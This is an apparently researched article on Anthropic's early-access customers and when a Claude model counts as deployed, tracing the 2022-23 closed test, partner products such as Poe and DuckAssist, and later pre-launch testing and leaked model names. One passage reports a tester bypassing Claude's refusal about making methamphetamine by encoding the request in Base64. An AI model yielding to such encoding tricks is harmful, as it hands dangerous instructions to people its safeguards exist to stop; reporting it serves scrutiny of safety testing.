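# Anthropic's early-access customers and the meaning of deployment, 2022 to 2026

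## Background: Claude, its releases and the Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic is an American company that develops the Claude family of AI models and sells access to them. Shortly before it releases a new model to everyone, it lets a small group of business customers try it, a practice called early access. Early access raises the question of when a model counts as deployed, which matters for Anthropic's own safety policy and for several laws.

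Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, according to gend.co's *Claude Opus 4.6*, but four companies had it some days earlier: Harvey, which makes software for lawyers; the shopping platform Shopify; and bolt.new and Lovable, whose customers build apps by describing them in words. The four recount what they did in Anthropic's *Behind the model launch* (2026), a promotional article from the week of the launch. Harvey ran the model through its own benchmark of legal work, where it scored 90.2%, and had experienced lawyers try it. An engineer at Shopify used it to translate a large software library from one programming language to another. By the end of the first day, the team at bolt.new had a shared document full of test apps and comments. The article's praise is weak evidence of the model's quality, but its account of the procedure is clear enough. Outside companies ran an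 unreleased model on real work in their own software, and their feedback helped Anthropic decide which version to release.

In ordinary usage, one could say either that Anthropic had deployed Opus 4.6 by then or that it had not. The model was already doing useful work for people outside Anthropic, and many would call that deployment. But the public could not yet buy it, and Anthropic had not announced it and could still change it.

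### The company and its models

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its planned stock-market listing, describes the company as a public benefit corporation. Delaware law requires it to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term good. Dario Amodei is its chief executive. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake in the company, can elect and remove a majority of the board's directors. The board must also consult the trust before changing the text of the safety policy.

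Claude models are large language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to write, reason and produce computer code. Anthropic sells several lines of them. It presented the newest in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* on 9 November 2026. The two are the same underlying model under different names. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and anyone may use it. Mythos is for vetted organisations.

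People can talk to Claude in Anthropic's own app, but companies that build products on it mostly use the API (application programming interface), which lets one program request something from another. The customer's software sends text over the internet to a server, where the model runs and returns an answer. The customer pays by the token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens sent and $40 per million tokens generated. Because customers never hold a copy of the model, Anthropic can give some accounts early access to a new model, while keeping it closed to others, with little more than a change in permissions, and it can withdraw that access later.

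### From training to launch

Training adjusts a model's weights, an enormous set of internal numbers, until the model performs well. During training, developers save copies of the model, called snapshots or checkpoints, and two snapshots of the same model can behave differently.

Outsiders may test a snapshot of a model long before Anthropic sells the finished version. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, dated its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 to 23 September, 47 days before the launch. Elsewhere METR calls the snapshot it tested "Model 3 Early", which suggests that later ones followed. Customers with early access test closer to launch, but they too cannot be sure that their version is the one that will ship, since Anthropic says that their findings influence the final version.

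Anthropic's staff normally use a model in their work before outsiders see it. The company reviews the model before this internal use begins and monitors the use afterwards; Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) discusses both at length. The internal work can be substantial. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 helped its engineers, before release, to complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. Safety evaluators such as METR get access at some point during this period, and selected customers usually get it in the last days. On launch day, Anthropic announces the model and opens it to its ordinary customers.

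When Anthropic launches a model, it publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests and risks. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known biological or chemical weapon, but that it could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Anthropic held the second judgment "with some uncertainty" and released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as the previous Fable model.

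Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. For a model that Anthropic finishes during the pause, the time between first use and launch has no known end.

### Why the starting date matters

Anthropic ties a number of things to a model's release, and safeguards are the clearest example. Many of them are classifiers, separate programs that scan requests and answers and block dangerous ones, and Anthropic fits them to each model. Its product page for Opus 5.5 describes the model as the first Opus to launch with safeguards similar in class to those of Fable 5.1. A reader can't tell from a model's safeguards at launch which ones it had a week earlier, when a handful of companies were already using it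 on their hardest problems.

The timing of risk assessments and publications raises the same difficulty. Suppose a company promises to finish its safety tests before it deploys a model. If early access counts as deployment, the company must finish the tests before the first customer gets access. If only the launch counts, it may keep testing while early-access customers use the model, and may even revise the model in response to what they find. The difference between the two deadlines is typically a matter of days, but it grows when a company restricts a model to selected organisations for months.

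There is a fair argument for treating the early-access period leniently. A few known companies under contract are less likely to build weapons than an anonymous public, and trying out a product with real users is a way to find its faults. When Anthropic introduced its safety policy in 2023, it compared the policy to the testing that carmakers and aircraft makers do before a product reaches the market. That comparison fits safety evaluators well but is less apt for early-access customers, who are buyers as well as testers and are checking whether the model is ready for their own users on launch day.

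### The Responsible Scaling Policy

In September 2023 Anthropic voluntarily adopted the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which concerns catastrophic risks. Its announcement described these as cases in which a model directly causes large-scale devastation, either because terrorists or states misuse it or because it acts on its own against its designers' intentions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, traces California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act in part to frameworks of this kind. Anthropic keeps the RSP apart from these laws and handles legal definitions in separate compliance documents. A model could in principle count as deployed under a law but not under the RSP, or the reverse.

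The first version of the policy centred on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which Anthropic modelled loosely on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous organisms. ASL-1 covered systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a program that only plays chess. ASL-2 covered models with early signs of dangerous abilities that were not yet of practical use to an attacker, and Anthropic placed the Claude models of 2023 there. A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a search engine or a textbook, or if it could act autonomously at a low level. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above undefined. It promised to pause if its models became too capable for its safeguards.

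In October 2024 Anthropic narrowed the meaning of an ASL, which had covered both a class of model and a set of safeguards, to the safeguards only. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The rewrite of February 2026 replaced that unconditional commitment. Anthropic now separates the plans it will carry out whatever its competitors do from recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot follow alone. It argues that if one careful developer stopped, the least careful would set the pace. That argument depends on other developers pressing ahead while one company waits, and Anthropic concedes in the same passage that this has not yet happened.

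The ASLs remain as names for existing protections. ASL-3, the one that still matters in practice, now covers classifiers, controls on who may bypass them, continual testing for ways to break them, and security against model theft.

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public list of the policy's versions, and the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) extends that list to July.

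| Version | In force from | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version, with the AI Safety Levels |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Capability thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New thresholds for weapons development and AI research |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Fewer kinds of insider within the scope of ASL-3 security |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite, with Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap |
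| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer threshold for automated AI research |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Power for the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside review of Risk Reports |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | New threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | New cut-off date for what a Risk Report covers; revised AI research threshold |

Anthropic does not appear to have released a later version of the policy by early December 2026. It did revise its Frontier Safety Roadmap on 19 October (Anthropic, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, 2026), but the Roadmap is a separate document that lists safety goals and target dates. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, which are separate from system cards. It issues one every three to six months, whether or not it has just launched a model, to describe the overall risk from its models.

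Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), a member of staff, decides how to interpret the policy in cases like that of Opus 4.6. The RSO approves relevant decisions on developing and deploying models, reviews major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy, and makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". The contract review could well cover some early-access agreements. The policy's governance section does not require the RSO's interpretations to be published, so an outsider may never learn how the officer has ruled on a particular arrangement.

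Such rulings matter because Anthropic has had trouble with its own wording before. In an October 2024 review of its first year under the RSP, it reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, under a definition of the interval that it admitted was ambiguous. In another case it had changed a test without updating the policy, though one reading of the text required an update. Anthropic judged the risk minimal in each case and committed to clarifying ambiguities proactively from then on.

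### Customers, employees, evaluators and resellers

Early-access customers are only one of the groups that use a Claude model before its launch, and the arguments about deployment differ from group to group.

Employees work under Anthropic's direct control, on systems it monitors. The main worry when they use a model is that the model itself will do damage from inside the company, for instance by sabotaging research. Misuse by the employees is a smaller concern.

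Safety evaluators are outsiders who try to find out how dangerous a model is. To assess Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of API access with the model's reasoning visible, scores on 212 benchmarks, written answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. It worked without pay. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) again had ten business days of access. METR's independence has limits. It drafts its summary, Anthropic may review and edit the text, and METR then approves the version for the system card. METR's researchers looked much further into the company for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They could state their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative.

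A newer group, embedded evaluators, falls between these two. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with these outsiders, who have "employee-like access".

Early-access customers use the same API as METR, perhaps in the same weeks, but for a different purpose. Harvey wanted to know whether Opus 4.6 was good at legal work and whether to offer it to law firms. Harvey's results and its lawyers' enthusiasm went into Anthropic's publicity, whereas METR's findings go into the system card. A customer may well notice something alarming and report it, but nobody has engaged it to look for such problems.

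Outsiders are most likely to confuse early-access customers with resellers. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud sell Claude to their own clients, and Anthropic earns revenue through them, as Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains. A cloud provider presumably has to prepare in advance to offer a new model on launch day, but it does so as a distributor. A coding-tool company such as Cursor or Replit also passes Claude on to its users, in a sense, but it sells its own programming software, with Claude as one component. It needs time with a new model to learn whether that software still works well with it.

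## The closed test of 2022 and 2023

Before Anthropic had anything on general sale, it let selected outsiders use Claude in a closed test. The test ran from late 2022 until 14 March 2023, when the company launched its first Claude models. It lasted months, whereas early access to a new model now usually lasts days, and it took place before Anthropic had a Responsible Scaling Policy. It was not fully closed, because at least two of the invited companies put Claude into products that the public could use during the test.

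### The model that Anthropic held back

Anthropic had a working Claude well before the test began. Its essay *Core views on AI safety* (8 March 2023) dates the first version to the spring of 2022 and says the company chose to use it for safety research "rather than public deployments". Perrigo's 2024 TIME profile, *Inside Anthropic*, puts the end of training in the summer. The two dates are close and may only refer to different stages of training. According to Perrigo, Amodei had never seen a chatbot that powerful, and he decided to keep testing it internally instead of releasing it. About three months later OpenAI, the rival laboratory that Anthropic's founders had left, launched ChatGPT.

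Accounts of why Anthropic waited differ. Roose (2023), who spent several weeks inside the company for the New York Times, reported in *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI* that employees feared how people might misuse the model. Amodei has mostly talked about competition. He told Perrigo that he had wanted to avoid setting off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems, and that the decision was probably right but "not totally clear-cut". He gave the same reason on a podcast that the Indian broadcaster NDTV reported in February 2026, adding that once another company had released its chatbot, Anthropic considered the race under way and felt free to release its own. He thought the delay had probably lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI and had gained the world a few months.

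A developer could hold back a model because it fears both misuse and a race, but the two worries imply different conditions for release. If the worry is misuse, the developer should wait until the model is safer or until it can monitor users more closely. If the worry is a race, a competitor's launch removes it immediately, even if the model is no safer. Both explanations Anthropic has given for starting to deploy Claude are about competition. Amodei said the race had begun, and Anthropic wrote in its March 2023 essay that the gap between Claude and the public state of the art had narrowed. The company had done months of internal testing by then, so it may well have been satisfied about misuse too, but neither explanation includes a test that Claude had to pass first.

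The order of events is also a little less certain than Amodei's account implies. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. The closed test began "late" that year, and no published source gives the day, so a few invited outsiders may have been using Claude before ChatGPT came out.

### Alpha or beta

Software companies usually call an early, rough test version an alpha and a later, more finished one a beta. Either is closed if people need an invitation to use it. In its launch announcement, *Introducing Claude* (2023), Anthropic says it had worked "for the past few months" with partners such as Notion, Quora and DuckDuckGo "in a closed alpha".

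Journalists called the test a "closed beta". The fullest description is TechCrunch's *Anthropic's Claude improves on ChatGPT but still suffers from limitations*, from January 2023. The testers in that article were individuals who talked to Claude through Slack, including Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at the data company Scale AI; Yann Dubois, a doctoral student at Stanford; and the AI researcher Dan Elton. They had begun posting about Claude on Twitter after an embargo on media coverage lifted. TechCrunch had asked for access but not received it, so its article relies on the testers' posts.

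On launch day TechCrunch gave a slightly different account, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches Claude, a Chatbot To Rival OpenAI's ChatGPT*. After a closed beta late in 2022, Anthropic had been "quietly testing Claude" with companies such as Quora, Notion and Robin AI. Taken literally, this means the beta ended before the companies came in, but in January TechCrunch was still writing about the beta in the present tense and reported that Anthropic might later open it to more people. The "few months" in Anthropic's own account, counted back from mid-March, also begin in about December, when the Slack testers were already at work.

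The most likely explanation is that there were two overlapping groups, individuals who chatted with Claude on Slack and companies that built it into their software. It is unclear from the record whether Anthropic ran them as one programme or gave them the same snapshot of the model. Search Engine Journal (2023) reported that Quora was using version 1.2 by launch week, which suggests that Anthropic had been revising Claude during the test.

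Terms for access to Claude still varied after the launch. *Anthropic introduces Claude, an AI assistant trained by an AI*, from the German technology site The Decoder, described the access available from launch day as a closed beta. Two weeks later, VentureBeat's *Anthropic quietly expands access to Claude* (2023) called Anthropic's chat website a "private alpha". Neither term reliably indicates who had the model or how finished it was, so this section uses "closed test" for the whole period before the launch.

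### Poe

The launch announcement lists six companies as partners, and Quora, the question-and-answer website, is the clearest case. It built Poe, an app for chatting with AI models from several suppliers. On 21 December, the technology blogger Gruber (2022) quoted an announcement by Quora's chief executive, Adam D'Angelo, that Poe would start on Apple's mobile devices by invitation only while Quora worked on capacity and gathered feedback. The quoted passage names no AI model, so it is uncertain whether the first invited users could talk to Claude.

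Quora then dropped the invitation requirement for Poe. On 7 February, Gruber (2023) quoted TechCrunch's report that the app had been open to anyone since Friday 3 February and offered chatbots from OpenAI and Anthropic. The next day, Nieman Lab's *Is the future about one all-knowing AI or many?* (2023) recommended Poe as a way to try ChatGPT next to "a new rival named Claude". The Hindu, an Indian newspaper, listed the app's three chatbots as Sage, Claude and Dragonfly. Its article gives a confused account of which company made Sage, but its account of Claude matches Nieman Lab's.

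Members of the public with an Apple device and a Quora account could therefore use Claude from 3 February, 39 days before the launch, without an invitation from Anthropic.

### Notion AI

Notion sells software for notes and documents. Its Notion AI feature can summarise a page, draft text or pull a list of tasks out of meeting notes. The company's chief executive, Ivan Zhao, says in a later essay, *The crucial moments and decisions leading up to the launch*, that he and his co-founder built the prototype during a company retreat, put it into a private alpha in November 2022 and spent ten weeks collecting feedback. More than two million people joined the waiting list. Notion (2023) opened the feature to everyone on 22 February. Each member of a workspace got twenty free responses, after which the feature cost $10 a month.

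These are the dates for Notion AI, and Claude may have been added to it later. Zhao writes in his essay that early access to OpenAI's GPT-4, in the autumn of 2022, convinced the company of what AI could do. The essay does not mention Claude. In Tech Brew's *Inside Notion's strategic bet on generative AI* (2023), an interview published three days after Claude's launch, Zhao named both OpenAI and Anthropic as suppliers. He said Notion chose different models for different jobs because some were fast, some cheap and some good at writing. Notion adapted the models mainly by rewording its prompts, and made no further changes when that worked.

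Anthropic's announcement quotes a Notion executive praising Claude's writing and summarising, and TechCrunch described Claude that day as part of the technology behind Notion AI. Anthropic also named Notion among its partners in the closed alpha. Some of Notion's ordinary users were therefore probably getting text from Claude between 22 February and 14 March. But Notion could also have tested Claude privately and switched it on for customers at the launch, and no published source rules that out.

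### DuckAssist

DuckDuckGo runs a search engine that promises not to track its users. SiliconANGLE's *DuckDuckGo launches generative AI search assistant* (2023) dates the launch of its AI feature, DuckAssist, to 8 March 2023 and names OpenAI and Anthropic as suppliers. In TechCrunch's *DuckDuckGo dabbles with AI search*, the company's founder, Gabe Weinberg, named Claude and OpenAI's Davinci as the models then in use. How DuckDuckGo divided the work between them is unclear.

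DuckAssist was also a beta, but anyone with DuckDuckGo's app or browser extension could use it in English without paying or logging in. The company planned to extend it to all its search users within weeks. DuckAssist gave the public a way to use Claude six days before Anthropic launched Claude itself.

Claude's use there was narrow. When a user asked a question that Wikipedia might answer, DuckDuckGo's software picked out the relevant sentences and had the model turn them into a short reply. DuckDuckGo said in its launch post that limiting the model to these sources made invented answers much less likely, but that it still expected mistakes.

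### Juni Learning, Robin AI and AssemblyAI

The other three partners' use of Claude is harder to date, because most of what is known about it comes from their chief executives' statements in Anthropic's announcement.

Juni Learning, an online education company, used Claude to run a tutor on the chat service Discord. Its chief executive, Vivian Shen, said the company had compared Anthropic with its competitors before choosing Claude. According to Search Engine Journal, students could ask the tutor for help at any hour with mathematics, science, writing, languages and preparation for American college entrance tests. Shen said Claude had given students better answers, which suggests they used it before the launch, but she gave no date.

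Robin AI, which sells software for reviewing contracts, used Claude to assess clauses and suggest wording that suited its customers better. Its chief executive, Richard Robinson, said that "since deploying Claude in our product" the company had seen more engagement from users and closed more deals. Those results would take at least a few weeks to appear, so paying customers of Robin AI must have been using Claude during the closed test.

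AssemblyAI sells other companies an API that transcribes and analyses recordings. Its chief executive, Dylan Fox, said that Anthropic's research helped it bring language features to customers faster. The rest of his statement was about the future, and it doesn't establish that any customer had reached Claude through AssemblyAI by 14 March.

| Partner | Product | Product open to its users | Claude in it before 14 March 2023 |
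|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | Poe, a chat app | 3 February 2023 | Yes, for 39 days |
| Notion | Notion AI, a writing assistant | 22 February 2023 | Likely, for up to 20 days |
| DuckDuckGo | DuckAssist, short answers in search results | 8 March 2023 | Yes, for 6 days |
| Juni Learning | A tutor on Discord | Date unknown | Probably |
| Robin AI | Contract review software | Date unknown | Yes, for an unknown time |
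| AssemblyAI | An API for audio | Date unknown | Unclear |

### How closed the test was

Anthropic decided which companies could build on Claude, and says it "chose these companies and products with care". Each company then decided who could use its product. Quora and probably Notion opened theirs to everyone in February, and DuckDuckGo followed in March. The list of partners stayed closed until 14 March, but the public could use Claude through a partner's product from 3 February at the latest.

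The partners' products gave their users very different amounts of control over Claude. In Poe, people could ask it anything in an open conversation. Notion AI combined ready-made requests, such as one for improving a passage, with a box for free text. In DuckAssist, people only supplied a question, and DuckDuckGo chose the material and the task. Someone who wanted to talk Claude into writing something dangerous would have had a far better chance in Poe than in DuckAssist. A policy based only on whether the public can use a model would treat these two products the same.

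The test could still reasonably be called closed, because Anthropic knew which companies had the model and could presumably have cut any of them off. But this control was over companies rather than individual users. People used Poe through accounts with Quora, and DuckDuckGo hid its users' identities from Anthropic.

Companies still had to request access after the launch on 14 March, and Anthropic's own chat website still had a waiting list. A spokesperson told VentureBeat that tens of thousands of people had joined it. On 31 March an Anthropic employee taped up a code granting access at an AI meetup in San Francisco, and the VentureBeat reporter who scanned it was using Claude within hours. Anyone could talk to Claude in Quora's app, Poe, which was the easiest way for the general public to use it both before the launch and for some time after.

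On 8 March, before the launch and on the day DuckAssist came out, Anthropic wrote in an essay that it had "begun deploying Claude". Robinson used the same verb for Robin AI's product. Neither defined the word, and no policy required them to. In the essay, Anthropic only promised that it would soon make public commitments not to develop models beyond a certain level of capability unless safety standards could be met, and that there would be outside evaluation. Those commitments became the first RSP, six months after the launch. But Anthropic understood the ordinary meaning of "deploying" in March 2023, and that meaning covered use by customers before a launch.

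### Testing "in the wild"

Anthropic said at the launch that the closed test had let it "carefully test out our systems in the wild". "In the wild" is fair, since members of the public were using the model in Poe, but Anthropic published so little about the test that it is harder to check how careful the testing was.

The announcement is mostly praise from partners and from users of Poe, one of whom found Claude more conversational than ChatGPT. Its one claim about safety is that early customers found Claude "much less likely to produce harmful outputs". Anthropic did not say which systems the customers had compared it with or how they had measured harm. Nor did it say how many people had used Claude, what had gone wrong or what it had changed as a result, and it does not appear to have published such an account later. When VentureBeat asked about safety, a spokesperson said that Claude had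 done well on the company's evaluations, without giving scores, and that it sometimes made things up.

The testers on Slack provided more detail. According to TechCrunch, Dubois found that Claude followed instructions more closely than ChatGPT but was worse at mathematics and programming. Elton tested its safeguards by asking how to make methamphetamine at home. Claude refused when he asked in plain English, but answered when he encoded the question in Base64, a standard way of representing data as a string of letters and digits. He also got it to invent a name for a nonexistent chemical and to give dubious instructions for producing weapons-grade uranium.

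Elton's findings are a few examples from one person, so they don't show how often Claude failed. But a careful test should find ways around a model's safeguards, and he had published this one weeks before Poe opened to the public. Anthropic did not mention it at the launch, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company had fixed it by then, or by 3 February.

The partners were poorly placed to find such problems. Juni Learning wanted good explanations for students and Notion wanted good prose, and both judged Claude on that. Their users' observations did not necessarily reach Anthropic either. DuckDuckGo promised that comments sent through the feedback link in DuckAssist would go to "us and us alone", and that its suppliers would not train their models on people's searches. This protected privacy but meant Anthropic depended on DuckDuckGo to pass on what it learned. The two companies do seem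 to have talked, since a DuckDuckGo executive thanked Anthropic in the launch announcement for working closely with it on the quality of the answers.

The stakes were lower than they are with current models. Anthropic later placed the Claude models of 2023 at ASL-2, so a loosely documented test was an acceptable way to learn. The company seems to have been stricter with the next model, Claude 2, which came out in July 2023. Roose reported that its release took months, partly because Anthropic's own testers kept finding new ways it could be dangerous.

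## Early access before a launch

After the March 2023 launch, Anthropic gradually opened Claude to ordinary business customers. Unlike during the closed test, an invitation now offered only access to the next model before its launch.

Few of the rules behind early access are public. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, which supplement its general contract terms, cover services in "pre-release, beta, preview or similar trial form". Anthropic provides these temporarily and "as-is", and warns that they may not suit live systems that people depend on. These terms seem to cover unreleased models, though Anthropic could equally have separate agreements with its testers.

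### Claude Opus 4.6, step by step

The fullest account of a single early-access period is still Anthropic's article on how Harvey, bolt.new, Shopify and Lovable used Opus 4.6. Anthropic picked the four companies, so their results may be better than most customers get.

The four companies received what Anthropic calls "pre-production research models" and set aside other work to find out what the model did well and where it failed. It is unclear whether all four had the same snapshot or which safeguards came with it.

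At bolt.new, the team opened a Slack channel for testing Opus 4.6 and agreed to hold back first impressions to avoid influencing one another. They ran the model through an automated system that scores app quality, bug fixing, understanding of existing code and visual design, then tested it by hand to find where it failed. One developer had a faulty chart that the previous model had failed to fix at least five times. Opus 4.6 found the cause on its first attempt. The program was sending eight searches at once to HubSpot, a customer database, and some other requests bypassed the code meant to keep it within HubSpot's limits. This is good, though limited, evidence because the developer knew the bug and could check the diagnosis.

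Opus 4.6 scored 90.2% on BigLaw Bench, Harvey's benchmark of realistic legal tasks. It was the first Anthropic model to pass 90%, and it got a perfect score on 40% of the tasks. If the overall figure is a plain average, the other 60% averaged about 84%, so most of the model's answers had something wrong or missing. One of Harvey's lawyers tried a single query and found the answer "smart and analytical". Anthropic treats the agreement between the benchmark and the lawyer as a strong signal, but one query is weak evidence of the model's quality.

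Ben Lafferty, the engineer behind Shopify's translation test, wanted a TypeScript library translated into Ruby for an internal prototype. The model first wrote a small adapter to run the library's existing tests on the new code, then translated almost all of the library in one pass, checking its work against those tests. Lafferty's colleague Paulo Arruda gave it a much vaguer job, moving an item from one page to a menu. The model did this and added many details he had not asked for, which pleased him.

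Lovable ran Opus 4.6 on design benchmarks and harder multi-step tasks while its engineers built apps to get a feel for the model. Alexandre Pesant, who leads engineering there, returned to a side project involving complicated subway maps and route planning, where earlier models had got stuck. He said Opus 4.6 "went further than others", but did not say that it finished.

Anthropic says that some of the feedback was critical but gives no example. Lafferty said this was one of the first early-access periods in which he had no substantial feedback, which implies that Shopify had tested several earlier models this way and that he usually had complaints about them.

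### The coding-tool companies

Companies that sell programming software appear repeatedly in these launches. Their products call the model many times during a single job, so a small change in its behavior can disrupt the whole product.

Of the early-access customers, Cognition, which makes an AI software engineer called Devin, has the longest public record of testing Claude models. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026), a profile of the company, its head of research, Silas Alberti, says his team has run nearly every generation of Claude since it built Devin in early 2024. He says the first real jump came with Claude 3.6 Sonnet, the common name for the improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024. Use of Devin inside Cognition tripled when the team connected it to that model. Alberti distrusts benchmarks because several models have scored well on them and then failed in his engineers'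 hands. Cognition therefore has its most discerning developers use each new model for a real day's work and asks whether they would keep the code. The profile does not specify how much of this testing took place before each launch.

Coding tools were at the centre of the Claude 3.7 Sonnet launch in February 2025, and Anthropic's announcement drew on early testing by Cursor, Cognition and Replit, among others. When Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 came out on 22 May 2025, *Anthropic, now worth $61 billion, unveils its most powerful AI models yet* (Goldman and Nolan, 2025) reported that some early testers had already tried the models on real tasks. A manager at the shopping company Rakuten said Opus 4 had written code on a complex project for nearly seven hours without help. Windsurf, a rival of Cursor, had no direct access to these models even on launch day.

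Early-access tests grew larger as the models improved. Anthropic let customers run their own tests of Claude Fable 5 before it launched on 9 June 2026. According to Outlook Respawn, the payments company Stripe used the model to carry out a migration across 50 million lines of Ruby code in a day, and estimated that a team of engineers would have needed more than two months. Cognition tried Fable 5 on Frontier Code, a benchmark it built because existing ones rewarded code that passed tests but was not good enough for a real product. Fable 5 scored about 30% on the hardest part, compared with around 10% for the previous Opus model, and the team at first suspected a bug in the test. Alberti later left the model working overnight and found it still making progress after eight hours. Cursor and Devin offered Fable 5 to their users at launch.

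Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, published on 24 July 2026, includes some two dozen reports from early-access customers. Among them are the makers of the coding products Devin, Cursor, Lovable, Kiro and the JetBrains editors. Lovable measured a 22% gain over Opus 4.7 on its hardest coding tasks, with much less variation between runs. Cursor found that Opus 5 scored just below Fable 5 on Cursor's own benchmark. Another customer had gone beyond trials and described a monitoring agent built on Opus 5 that managed part of its own memory "in production". Anthropic states in its terms that a pre-release service may be unsuitable for production use.

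The introduction to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) does not name the testers of the model, which launched on 22 September. One migrated 680,000 lines of code in less than a day. Another had several Claude models each build a game from a single prompt and scored Opus 5.5 highest for graphics and polish.

### Honeycomb

None of these announcements gives the date a customer first received a model. The available dates come mostly from accidents, the best known of which occurred in Cursor.

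On 8 July 2026 a developer who posts as Chetaslua published screenshots of Cursor's model menu with an unfamiliar entry, Claude Honeycomb EAP. *Claude Opus 5 Next Week?* (2026), a review of the rumours published a week later by the software agency Valletta Software, reproduces the listing, which described an Anthropic research model in early access preview "with per-turn controls and safety fallbacks". The model could take in a million tokens at once and ran at "extra high effort", a setting that makes it reason for longer. Cursor withdrew the entry within hours. By then Chetaslua had run two prompts on the model, according to 新智元's *神秘Opus 5意外曝光！达里奥紧急开会* (2026), a Chinese report whose title refers to the accidental exposure of a mysterious Opus 5. Anthropic made no comment.

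Opus 5 launched 16 days after the screenshots, but whether it was Honeycomb is unconfirmed. Honeycomb's million-token input is weak evidence, because every current Claude model in the same menu had one too. The phrase about fallbacks is stronger evidence. A safety fallback passes a request to a second model when the first model's safeguards block it. 新智元 took the second model to be Opus 4.8 and treated the phrase as the only hard evidence that Honeycomb ranked above it. But the listing, as Valletta Software transcribed it, did not name the second model, and its identification as Opus 4.8 was one commentator's reading.

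Opus 5 fitted the commentator's guess well when it came out. Anthropic confirmed that requests flagged on Opus 5 fall back to Opus 4.8 by default in its own apps, and it listed an extra-high effort setting for the model. Cursor was also an early-access customer. However, Fable 5 already used the same fallback, so another new model of that rank would have matched the listing equally well. Honeycomb was probably a snapshot of Opus 5, and quite possibly not the one Anthropic released.

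The listing is also a rare public sign that a model in early access already had some safeguards attached. And if Chetaslua did run those prompts, someone with no known invitation from Anthropic used an unreleased model through a partner's menu. Cursor seems to have allowed this by mistake, whereas Quora opened Claude to the public on purpose in 2023, but in both cases the partner's software determined who could reach the model.

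### Names that end in "eap"

In August 2026 the letters EAP, for "early access program", appeared in two more model names, claude-marshmallow-eap and claude-melon-eap. According to *刚刚，Claude两个新模型曝光* (2026), a report on "two new Claude models" by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, a developer found both in Anthropic's API, and several others confirmed them there and on the chat service Discord. Early testers preferred Marshmallow to Melon, and some liked its conversation better than Opus 5's. Neither seemed to belong to the stronger Fable line.

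机器之心 read the food names as a change from the animal names Anthropic had used for internal projects, though Honeycomb had already broken that pattern in July. The newsletter Universe of AI also mentions an earlier experiment named Horchata, after the sweet drink, which appeared briefly in Anthropic's line-up.

A name in the API is better evidence than a rumour because other developers can look for it too. It shows that Anthropic had set up a model under that name, and the suffix indicates that Anthropic meant it for outside testers. Comments from people who have used the model, if genuine, show that testing had begun. But access may have begun weeks before a sighting, and a sighting doesn't establish the model's final name or that it will go on sale. Valletta Software notes that some early-access models in Cursor were released soon afterwards, while Cursor pulled others that never came out.

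Opus 5.5 launched 29 days after the August report and may or may not have been one of the two models the testers tried. Anthropic puts Opus 5.5 level with Fable 5.1 on most work, which counts against a match because the August testers thought neither model was in the Fable class. But Anthropic may have improved the model in the meantime, or the testers may have judged it on a handful of conversations.

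A model's name appearing on a cloud provider's platform is even weaker evidence that customers were testing it. Valletta Software cites an identifier for Claude Sonnet 5, containing the date 3 February, that appeared on Google's cloud platform before the model launched on 30 June 2026. Google resells the model, so it may only have been preparing for launch day.

### How long early access lasts

In its account of Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes the length of early access before launch as "days". The word is vague, but nothing contradicts it for that model. The evidence for Opus 5 is firmer. In the launch announcement, one early-access customer describes giving the model a "chief-of-staff role" over some programming environments "over one weekend". Opus 5 launched on a Friday, so that weekend began no later than Saturday 18 July, six days before the launch.

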